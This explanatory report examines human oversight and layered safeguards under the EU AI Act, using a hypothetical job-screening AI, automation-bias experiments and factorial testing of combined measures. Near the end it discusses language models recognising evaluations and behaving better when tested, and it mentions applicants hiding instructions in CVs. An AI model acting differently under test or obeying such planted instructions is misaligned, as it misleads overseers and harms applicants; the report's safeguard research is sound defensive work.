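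Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. The organisation using it may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities. Job screening has no such rule, and a second recruiter would not necessarily solve the maternity-leave problem, because both recruiters could be reading the same summary with the sentence missing.

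### How people respond to biased hiring advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to select applicants for interview. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three. Four of the applicants were similarly qualified; two were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the group. The fifth was clearly unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention.

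The researchers simulated the AI recommendations so they could control the bias. They based the moderate level on biases they had measured in real language models. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs.

| AI advice | Share of recommendations favouring White applicants | Estimated chance that a participant chose more White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
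| Moderate bias towards White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White applicants | 0% | 9% |

Participants favoured neither group without biased advice, but they reproduced moderate bias in the advice almost exactly and resisted severe bias only a little. In some conditions, the advice influenced even participants who said it was poor or unimportant. Most participants were not professional recruiters, though hiring experience made no clear difference to the results.

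The Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with professionals, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In 2023, the researchers recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices, each between two applicants, either for a job or for a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that measured how much borrowed money they would return. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

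One group of professionals decided alone, a second had advice from a "generic" AI system that took gender and nationality into account, and a third had advice from a "fair" system that left them out. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared among those advised by the fair system, while those advised by the generic system discriminated against women and Italians. Human oversight therefore did not prevent the generic system's discrimination, even though the researchers had warned participants that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. This suggests that a warning may not be enough for a provider to meet its duty on automation bias.

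These professionals often went against the system's advice. Even when a system graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But they were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one, and they sometimes overrode the fair system to suit their own preferences. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from an algorithm, rather than automation bias.

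People followed AI advice more closely in one experiment than in the other, perhaps because one used professionals with money at stake and the other gave people only minutes to read several CVs. In both, biased advice led to biased choices. Even if an employer's recruiters change 45% of the software's recommendations, that does not show that their oversight is effective, because they may have changed the wrong ones.

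### How other measures affect what a reviewer notices

A good filter removes the most obvious errors, and those may be the ones that keep reviewers alert. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects, while feeling highly confident, because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence.

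The researchers had earlier interviewed 12 regular AI users. One said that once the system was doing a good job, "I become mindless." Another became careful again after an AI system cited a nonexistent article. If a filter had removed that citation, the user would have avoided one error but lost the reason to look for others. The experiment did not test a filter, so this is an inference, but the same could happen to a recruiter who sees hundreds of tidy summaries.

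A reviewer can reasonably check less when errors are rarer. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which an AI model reviewed figures that another AI had taken from company accounts. A full check took the reviewer 27 minutes and a missed error meant a loss of 10 hours, so full checks were worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%. The model checked more as the stated error rate rose, though not exactly as the theory predicted.

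That test did not directly measure how people behave, but they face the same trade-off. Suppose a filter reduced the share of misleading summaries from 8% to 2%. A recruiter with the same costs would have good reason to stop opening the original applications, and the remaining 2% would go unnoticed. The rejected applicants would bear most of the harm, so a recruiter who considers only the employer's costs would probably stop checking too soon.

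Filters that raise too many false alarms cause a different problem. Suppose 10 of 1,000 applications contain hidden instructions, and the scan detects nine of them but also flags 5% of the honest applications. The recruiter gets about 59 warnings, only nine of them correct. After opening a few dozen honest applications, many recruiters would start dismissing the warnings without reading them. Dissanayake and colleagues cite research linking repeated checking to mental strain and fatigue, but that research does not show how quickly recruiters would learn to ignore a filter.

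Explanations can also make wrong advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians, nearly all qualified dermatologists, questions about skin conditions. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an AI answer with cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

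The danger was greatest when the AI was wrong but its sources seemed to support it. Physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in only eight of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when no source seemed to support the wrong answer. The numbers are small, and because the researchers did not randomly assign the apparent support, other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an earlier randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

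The job-screening software's written summary works much like an explanation. If it describes a gap in employment next to a low score, the score looks justified. The filter has deleted the words "maternity leave", which would have made a recruiter doubt the score.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Individual experiments differ in their tasks and AI systems, so meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, give a better idea of the general pattern. They usually measure effects in standard deviations so that results from different tests can be compared.

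*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them improved the result when the people were better than the AI, but made it worse when the AI was better.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The agents collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Results varied widely, and the researchers themselves checked only small samples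 of the agents' work.

The comparison with people working alone might interest an employer deciding whether to buy the software. To evaluate human oversight, an assessor needs to know what the recruiter adds to the software, and cannot assume that a human check helps. If the software judges applications better than the recruiter does, the recruiter's changes may on average make the selection worse.

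However, a recruiter who makes the ranking slightly less accurate overall might still prevent a few serious cases of discrimination, the kind of risk that oversight under Article 14 is mainly meant to reduce. The meta-analyses do not measure this benefit separately, so a provider would have to test how often reviewers catch harmful errors.

### Green's argument that oversight rules can protect bad systems

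*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some let people depart from an algorithm's advice, and the strictest call for "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that most research shows people cannot reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies depend on.

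Meaningful oversight usually means that people can override the algorithm, understand it and avoid relying on it too much. Article 14 asks for much the same. Green finds problems with all of these:

- **Overriding:** American judges often departed from algorithms' advice to release defendants, which led to more detention. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same risk score.
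- **Understanding:** explanations did not help people use predictions better, and sometimes increased their trust in wrong ones.
- **Avoiding over-reliance:** automation bias persisted even after people had received training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

Green's more serious criticism is that these policies make flawed systems seem acceptable. If lawmakers believe a person will catch the errors, they have less reason to ask whether the algorithm is good enough to use at all. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, for example, knew of concerns about errors and bias in a tool that predicts reoffending, but still allowed judges to use it in sentencing, relying on their discretion to correct it.

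Organisations can also use oversight to shift blame to the human reviewer. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it said the algorithm was only a second opinion that staff would review. The job-screening company could advertise its scores as fairer than human judgement and, after a complaint, say that the recruiter made the decision. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, warns against using a human reviewer to deflect accountability.

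This criticism applies only partly to the AI Act. Green wrote about government algorithms when the Act was still a proposal, and under the final Act a recruiter's presence does not excuse the provider from the requirements on data, accuracy and robustness. Article 9 also puts reducing risk through design first. The criticism matters most for the residual risk. If the company accepts a filter that misses half of the unfair rejections because it expects recruiters to catch most of the rest, the system's approval depends on the recruiters' ability to spot unfair rejections, which the company may never have tested.

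Green would keep human oversight but require agencies to justify using an algorithm, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to obtain public review and approval before adopting the algorithm. A provider could include such evidence in a conformity assessment without any change in the law.

### When oversight works better

People sometimes catch a machine's mistakes. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine mention drivers who took control of autonomous cars in dangerous situations and British child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's advice. Green cites a similar study from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many errors. The staff may have had information about the families that the algorithm lacked.

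Independent information also helped physicians in a randomised trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The 72 physicians diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice was seriously wrong for three of the patients. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light based on how three other AI models rated each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the trial does not show which of the two aids helped.

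For the job-screening software, the obvious independent source is the original application. If recruiters see the software's summary first and must click through to the application, many will probably rely on the summary. The company could show the two side by side, or ask recruiters to judge the application before they see the score. In the 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this finding is exploratory and does not prove that dividing the work caused the improvement. The recruiter could, for instance, look into employment gaps while the software checks qualifications.

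Training alone does not seem to be enough. In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice had no deliberate errors. The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

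More time for each review probably helps, but the evidence is limited. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studies medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), they gave up a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice. Time pressure did not change how often this happened, but it seemed to make the errors larger. Participants in the American hiring experiment had about a minute for each qualified CV, while a recruiter who handles 200 applications an hour has 18 seconds for each.

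Recruiters also need to know when to use their authority to override the software. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals asked for clearer guidance on this. They also tended to put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness.

Laux and Ruschemeier give an example of how hard the decision can be. A provider states that its software selects applicants from minority groups at a rate at least 80% of that of the most successful group. The recruiter sees that it has selected three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. This is a sign of unfairness by the provider's own standard, but the recruiter may still consider the selection fair and leave it unchanged.

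### What an assessor can check before sale

The job-screening company may have no customers yet when it assesses its software, so it cannot observe the recruiters who will use it. It can still examine many of the conditions that affect how well those recruiters will oversee the software. The causes in the table come from Laux and Ruschemeier, and the checks are examples of what an assessor could do about them.

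| Cause of automation bias | Who mainly controls it | Possible check before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Interface and information shown | Provider | Watch recruiters use the finished screen with the filter switched on |
| Instructions | Provider | See whether recruiters who have read them know when to override a score |
| Training | Employer | Use trial participants with the training that the instructions require |
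| Workload | Employer | Repeat the trial at a normal and a heavy workload |
| Accountability for decisions | Employer | Confirm that the software can record changes and the reasons for them |
| Tiredness and personality | Employer, in part | Include long sessions and recruiters with different levels of experience |

The most informative check would be a trial in which the assessor plants known errors, such as low scores caused by maternity leave, among ordinary applications. A demonstration of the override button would not show whether recruiters catch a smaller share of errors when the filter is in place. In the earlier example, recruiters caught 60% of unfair rejections without the filter. If 35 unfair rejections remained with both in place, the recruiters caught only 15 of the 50 that the filter missed, or 30%.

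Planted errors also make automation bias easier to prove in a test than in court. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, a single decision is rarely enough to prove automation bias, and people may disagree about what the correct decision would have been. In a test with planted errors, the assessor knows which scores are wrong and can observe many decisions.

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but doubt that legislators or standards bodies would require such expensive testing for every high-risk system. A checklist based on current research would be cheaper and could help an assessor spot an overloaded screen or unclear instructions, but it would not show how many errors recruiters miss.

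The company can state in its instructions the conditions under which the trial succeeded, for example that recruiters handled no more than 20 applications an hour and saw each original next to its summary. An employer could then judge whether the result applies to its own office. Under Article 26, employers must use the system according to the instructions, but the assessor cannot verify in advance that they will.

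*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report on the Joint Research Centre's experiment, therefore recommends monitoring the decisions that people and AI reach together, as well as testing the AI for bias. It also recommends that reviewers be able to justify their overrides and see data on their own performance and biases. An assessor could check before sale that the software supports this. For instance, the software could record when a recruiter opened the original application and what the filter had deleted from the summary, so that the employer can later see whether recruiters are missing the same kind of error.

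## How a combined effect can be measured

In a trial with planted errors, an assessor can count how many unfair scores get past each safety measure. The assessor can then compare those counts with results from testing each measure separately to see whether the measures help or hinder one another. A precise answer can take thousands of test cases, and it may no longer apply if the software, its users or the applicants change.

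### An example with three measures

Suppose 10,000 people apply through the job-screening software, and 1,000 of them would get a discriminatory assessment without safeguards. Suppose also that when the company tests each measure alone, the model's safety training misses 10% of these cases, the filter misses 20% and the reviewer misses 30%.

If the measures fail independently, each one misses the same share of cases whatever the others do, and six discriminatory assessments remain:

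1,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 6

But the cases that get past the safety training may be unusually hard for the filter. Suppose it misses 60% of them. The filter also deletes information that the reviewer needs, so the reviewer misses 80% of what is left:

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 48

Eight times as many applicants are now treated unfairly, although the separate test results are the same as before.

The 60% and the 80% are conditional miss rates. Each is the share of cases that a measure misses among those that got past the earlier measures. For any number of measures, with the bar meaning "given that":

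joint miss rate = P(1 misses) × P(2 misses | 1 missed) × P(3 misses | 1 and 2 missed) × …

This formula holds whether or not the measures are independent, but it covers only the original 1,000 cases. Measures can also create new errors. In the experiment with seven measures on Vicuna, the complete system refused harmless requests that no single measure had refused. A trial should therefore count the errors among all 10,000 applications.

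*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The usual argument for layered safeguards multiplies their separate failure rates, which assumes that the failures are independent. Software engineers have long had reason to doubt this assumption. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written by different people to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would allow. A recent study of AI-written code found the same pattern across 12 models. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures were independent.

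### Expressing the interaction as a number

The interaction of two measures can be defined as a natural logarithm:

interaction = ln(observed joint miss rate ÷ product of the separate miss rates)

The safety training and the filter together miss 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 of the cases, while the product of their separate rates is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The interaction is ln(0.06/0.02), or about 1.1. Zero would mean that the measures fail independently. A positive number means that more errors get through than expected from the separate tests, and a negative number means that fewer do. On this logarithmic scale, a tripling and a fall to one third have the same size but opposite signs.

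A fairly weak link between failures is enough to produce an interaction of 1.1. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact relationship for two measures with miss rates p₁ and p₂, where ρ is the correlation between their failures:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two measures miss 10% and 20% of cases, both miss the same case 2% of the time when their misses are independent, but 6% of the time when their misses have a correlation of 0.33. When miss rates are low, their product is so small that a little overlap can make the joint miss rate several times larger.

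Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, made this comparison for safeguards that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent takes them. The test included 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked. Some safeguards were language models acting as judges, and another was a set of fixed rules that search the text for patterns. The last column applies the formula above to Yang's results.

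| Pair | Miss rates alone | Predicted together | Observed together | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | about 1.5 |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | about −0.1 |

Only seven actions got past both the rules and the judge, so the second result is imprecise, and Yang does not claim to have proved independence. Still, the difference between the pairs suggests that a provider gains more from adding a different kind of safeguard than a second one of the same kind.

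Yang also found that a safeguard's own score is a poor measure of what it adds. An extra set of rules cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught nothing that any group of three AI judges had missed. Similarly, the job-screening company could improve its filter's test score for a year without preventing any unfair assessments.

A positive interaction can occur because one measure interferes with another, as when the filter hides information from the reviewer, or because some cases are hard for both. Yang estimated that hard cases accounted for 32% to 62% of the judges' overlap, depending on the method. The cause matters because the company can fix interference by redesigning the filter, whereas shared difficulty calls for a measure with different weaknesses.

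Shared failures also limit what extra measures can achieve. According to *SAGE* (2026), if a common cause may defeat every safeguard in some share of cases, a provider cannot show that the safeguards together miss a smaller share. Suppose 1% of the 1,000 discriminatory assessments involve CVs in a language that the model, the filter and the reviewer all read poorly. Those ten cases, more than the predicted six, could then get through however many similar measures the company adds.

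### Switching measures on and off

To find out which measures interact, the company can run a factorial test, which tries every combination of measures switched on and off. Three measures need 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 configurations. The table completes the hypothetical example with results for the two pairs that include the reviewer.

| Measures switched on | Errors left, from 1,000 | Predicted if independent | Interaction |
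|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | – | – |
| Safety training | 100 | – | – |
| Filter | 200 | – | – |
| Reviewer | 300 | – | – |
| Safety training and filter | 60 | 20 | 1.1 |
| Safety training and reviewer | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Filter and reviewer | 160 | 60 | 1.0 |
| All three | 48 | 6 | 2.1 |

Both interactions involve the filter, and together they account for the whole gap between six and 48 errors. In the table, the safety training and the reviewer alone leave only 30 errors, so the company would do better without the filter. The filter must be interfering with the reviewer, because shared difficulty, where measures miss the same cases, could make the filter useless but could not make it harmful.

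In a trial, the company can easily remove the reviewer by treating the software's score as final. Testing without the safety training is harder, because only the model's developer has a version without it.

*CAFE* (Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool for running such tests. The tool runs every combination of an AI system's components, has a language model and people rate the answers, and estimates the effect of each component and each pair. A developer can switch a component off by setting it to "none". In a demonstration, 18 versions of a question-answering system each answered 50 questions. One component was a dummy that did nothing, and the tool correctly found that it had no effect. The tool also found that the choice of language model mattered most when the system had no documents to consult. The demonstration did not test safety measures, but a provider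 could use the same method for them.

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested a combination of two safeguards, including human oversight, in an AI system that carries out economic research, from choosing a question to writing the paper. The first safeguard is fixed code that processes the data, so that the language model cannot write its own. The second is a person who approves the work at three points. The researchers ran each configuration 20 times and recorded how often the result had a critical defect.

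| | With human approval | Without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

Fixed code alone cut failures to 50% of the original rate, and human approval alone cut them to 64%. If the two were independent, 22.5% of runs would fail with both in place. In fact 20% failed, an interaction of about −0.1. But each configuration had only 20 runs, and one more failure in the combined configuration would have made the interaction positive. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.3 to 1.1, so the true combined failure rate could be anywhere from about a quarter of the predicted rate to three times that rate.

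The choice of scale also affects the conclusion. Zhu and colleagues found that removing both safeguards raised failures by 50 percentage points, while the effects of removing each one alone add up to 40. They cautiously take this as a sign that the safeguards complement each other. But in the same data, human approval reduced failures by 25 points without fixed code and by only 15 with it, which suggests some overlap. On the logarithmic scale, the two safeguards look almost independent. A provider should choose its scale before the trial so that it can't pick the one that makes the result look best.

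### Testing only some of the combinations

The number of configurations doubles with each added measure, so seven measures produce 128. The number grows faster when components have more than two settings. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) describes a question-answering system with 30,720 possible configurations, from which an algorithm selected 242 for testing.

A fractional factorial design is a balanced selection of this kind. It requires fewer runs than testing every combination, but it leaves some effects indistinguishable from each other, a problem statisticians call aliasing. Sengupta (2026) used one in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* to study five changes to the design of small language models, running 16 of the 32 combinations twice each. With this selection, the interaction between any two changes cannot be distinguished from the interaction among the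 other three. Repeating the runs showed how much the results vary by chance, but separating these effects would have required running other combinations.

In the job-screening example, a balanced half of the eight configurations consists of each measure alone and all three together, which leave 100, 200, 300 and 48 errors. These four results can't separate the effect of the safety training from the interaction between the filter and the reviewer. Based on them, the safety training appears to cut errors to 28% of what they would otherwise be, on average, whereas all eight results give 17%. The company would underestimate the safety training because of that interaction. With only three measures, it should probably run all eight configurations.

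With more measures, it makes better sense to test only a fraction of the combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) reports testing four components in eight of their 16 possible combinations. The researchers then added the combination their analysis predicted would be best, because it was not among the eight. A provider should likewise always include the configuration it plans to sell.

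Another option that needs few configurations is to test the complete system and then remove one measure at a time. This takes four configurations for three measures and eight for seven. In the example, the company would find 48 errors with all three measures, 160 without the safety training, 60 without the reviewer and 30 without the filter, so it would discover that the filter does harm. This method can mislead if two measures back each other up. Removing either one changes little, so both look unnecessary, but removing both could cause many more errors.

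### Testing only the finished system

If the company tests only the finished software with a reviewer, it finds 48 remaining discriminatory assessments. That figure includes the effects of every interaction, known or unknown, and an assessor can compare it directly with a limit. The company has to test the system before sale anyway. But the total does not show that the filter is causing the problem or that removing it would help.

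If the software logs each step of the same test, the company can also calculate conditional miss rates for the filter and the reviewer. For example, if 100 errors get past the safety training, 60 of those get past the filter and 48 of those get past the reviewer, the filter missed 60% of the errors that reached it and the reviewer missed 80%. The log cannot show what the reviewer would have done without the filter, so the company still needs at least one test with the filter switched off.

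Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, compare the two approaches for software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays before a person reads them. A "black box" trial measures how many cancers the person and the software miss together. A "clear box" model divides that figure according to what the software did:

P(person misses) = P(person misses | software succeeds) × P(software succeeds) + P(person misses | software fails) × P(software fails)

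If the two conditional rates differ, the person's performance depends on the software's. The more detailed model is harder to build, but it can help predict results in new circumstances. For instance, if the reviewers at another employer missed only 50% of the errors that reached them, the job-screening company could predict 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 remaining errors. This assumes the other two rates stay the same, which the company would have to check.

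A company needs to test the finished system if someone is trying to defeat its safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that researchers often attack each measure separately and compare which harmful requests get through. However, the same request may have got past each measure with a different prompt, so the results do not show whether any one prompt would defeat them all. An applicant who hides instructions in a CV, for example, has to get the same file past both the filter and the model. The company must attack the complete software to measure how often that works.

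It probably makes the most sense to test the finished system first. If too many errors remain, or if one measure changes another's input, the company can switch off the measures involved and test again.

### How many cases a test needs

If a test of n independent cases finds no errors, the true error rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is about 3/n. This approximation is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

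To show that fewer than six in 10,000 applicants get a discriminatory assessment, the company therefore needs about 5,000 cases without an error. A reviewer who handles 20 applications an hour would need 250 hours to check them. The software's true error rate also has to be below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. If the rate were exactly six in 10,000, a test of 5,000 cases would contain three errors on average, and the software would pass only 5% of the time.

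Detecting a bad result takes much less work. If 48 in 10,000 applicants are treated unfairly, a test of 625 applications has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. A trial can therefore show that the safeguards undermine each other, even if it is far too small to prove that they work well together.

The company can also save time by testing only applications that would lead to discrimination without safeguards, which make up a tenth of the total. If 500 of these produce no error, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.6% for such cases, or six in 10,000 applications overall. This works only if the selected cases resemble those in real use and the estimate of one tenth is right.

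*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to tests of AI models. If a model causes harm in 1% of cases, a test needs 299 cases to keep the chance of finding no harm below 5%. If the rate is 0.1%, the test needs 2,995 cases, more than any of the eight test collections in the study contained. Even rarer failures can be almost impossible to measure directly. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a model that produces an unsafe answer once in a million attempts. A test with ten attempts per prompt would probably never detect this.

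Similar test cases provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Suppose the company makes its 5,000 test CVs by writing 200 and producing 25 versions of each. If the results within each group have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's correction divides the sample size by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4. The test then provides only as much evidence as about 1,470 independent cases, and the upper limit rises from six in 10,000 to about 20 in 10,000. This is a rough approximation, but it shows why the number of test cases alone is not enough to judge a result.

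The company should also run each application more than once, because a language model can respond differently each time. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run gave a different verdict from the majority of 20 runs for about 7.5% of prompts. Three runs reduced this to about 5%. Repeated runs make each result more reliable, but the company still needs to test new applications.

Measuring an interaction takes fewer cases than proving that errors are very rare. If the company tested 1,000 hard applications in each configuration, the 95% interval for the interaction of 1.1 would run from about 0.8 to 1.4. With 100 in each, it would run from just above zero to more than 2. Using the same applications in every configuration usually narrows the interval. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) describes a plan to do this in tests of AI agents by replaying the same faults in each version and examining the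 cases where only one version causes damage. In job screening, if the reviewer repeatedly judged an application correctly without the filter and wrongly with it, that would be direct evidence of interference.

A company that has tested each measure separately might multiply the upper limits to be cautious. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that this compounds the pessimism in each limit. The result can therefore be too cautious if the measures are independent, but it can still be too optimistic if they tend to fail together.

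### What to count as a failure

Even with enough cases, the result depends on what the company counts as a failure. In Yang's test, some safeguards could refer an action to a person. One AI judge missed 1.4% of harmful actions if referrals counted as successes and 9.8% if they did not. Changing how referrals were counted reversed five of the study's conclusions. The job-screening company would face a similar choice if its filter flagged a manipulated CV and the recruiter ignored the warning. It can avoid the problem by counting what finally happens to the applicant.

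A report also needs to give the number of cases. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines what several AI developers published and notes that a failure rate of 0% reported without a sample size or a rounding rule may not even mean zero failures. With no errors in 50 applications, the true error rate could still be almost 6%, about ten times the limit for 500 applications with no errors.

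### When a result may not apply to real use

Test cases often differ from those that a system meets in practice. Kaur compared two common collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user requests and found that the prompts within each collection resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. Some difference is expected, because ordinary requests include few deliberate attacks. But without evidence that test cases represent actual use, even thousands of tests without an error do not establish an upper limit on the error rate in practice.

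The company can check that its test cases are hard enough by running them with the safeguards switched off. If the model still treats everyone fairly, the cases cannot show whether the safeguards work. Kaur recommends a similar control, in which evaluators try their method on a model they know has the problem. The company can also vary the conditions. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) describes a test with eight combinations of treatment type, positive or negative wording, and single or repeated questions. For job screening, the company could vary the reason for an employment gap and the type of job.

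Adding many hard cases to a trial can distort its results. Strigini and colleagues note that trials of X-ray software contain far more cancers than ordinary screening, where fewer than 1% of patients have cancer, and that this may change how people read the images. Recruiters who find an unfair score in every tenth application will probably stay more alert than those who find one in a thousand, so a trial with hundreds of planted errors could make them look better at catching errors than they would be at work.

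The way a system is used can also change after the test. The fixed rules in Yang's study missed about 6% of harmful actions in the two collections that the rules' developers had worked on, but 53% in a third collection about cloud services and other unfamiliar subjects. The job-screening company's filter could have a similar drop in performance if the company tested it on applications for office jobs and then sold the software to hospitals. The model may also change without notice. Yang requested one version of an AI judge but received another in 50 of 112 batches, and discovered this only by recording the version for every call.

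Another difficulty is that language models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that a model may then behave better than it would in real use, or worse if it infers that its actions have no consequences. The size of this effect is disputed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which making a model more or less aware of a test changed its behaviour, and others in which adding or removing written remarks about being tested had little effect on its answers. Reading a model's reasoning cannot rule out such awareness, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out.

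*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an opinion on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. A job-screening model is less likely to recognise a test made from ordinary CVs, but 500 almost identical applications that all mention maternity leave could reveal the test. If the model then scored them more fairly than usual, the company would overestimate how well the model's safety training works and send the reviewer fewer errors than in real use. The company could reduce this risk by using real past applications, with the applicants' permission, and changing only the detail it wants to test.

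## Whether assessors have the access and skill to test combinations

An assessor needs the skill to design the test and enough access to switch each of the job-screening software's safety measures on and off. The company assesses itself, so its engineers can run the trial, but it licenses the language model and cannot remove the model's safety training. Notified bodies, which assess biometric systems and many regulated products, can face the same obstacle, and there may be too few of them to run many such trials.

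### How an organisation becomes a notified body

An organisation that wants to assess AI systems for others applies to its country's notifying authority, the public office that vets assessors. The application normally includes an accreditation certificate. An applicant without one must supply all the documents the authority needs to verify and monitor its fitness, according to SpringLex, an online copy of the original Act.

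If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited and two months if it is not. The notification covers the assessment procedures and the types of AI system concerned, according to SpringLex's *Article 30 Notification procedure*. Only bodies that have completed this process may act as third-party assessors under the Act, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*.

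According to DATUREX's *Recital 126*, a copy of one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, such a body must show independence, competence, suitable cybersecurity and no conflicts of interest. Article 31 requires the body to be independent of the provider and the provider's competitors, and bars its assessors from helping to design or market high-risk systems or doing consultancy work that would compromise their judgement. An expert who helped a company plan a joint trial of its safety measures could not then assess the result.

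Providers pay the bodies that assess them. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private organisations under contract to providers. A body that insisted on an expensive trial with human reviewers might lose future clients to a less demanding body.

Article 31 requires assessors to have permanent access to staff with experience of the relevant types of AI system, of data and computing, and of the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. It does not mention experience of running experiments with people. The European network of accreditation bodies recommends that assessors under Annex VII meet EN ISO/IEC 17065, a standard for organisations that certify products. Jacobs and colleagues agree, because these assessors must examine both the technical documentation and the quality management system. Testing laboratories have a separate standard, EN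 ISO/IEC 17025.

A notified body could be very good at examining files but have little practice in measuring how a filter affects a reviewer. It can subcontract these measurements to a specialist laboratory if the provider agrees, but it remains responsible for the work.

### The codes for types of AI system

The European Union's 2026 amendment added Annex XIV, a list of 22 codes that define which systems a notified body may assess. An applicant chooses the codes it wants, and the notifying authority uses them in the notification.

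| Group | Codes | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| AIP | 11 | AI in products, with one code for each product law in Section A of Annex I |
| AIB | 3 | Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation, emotion recognition |
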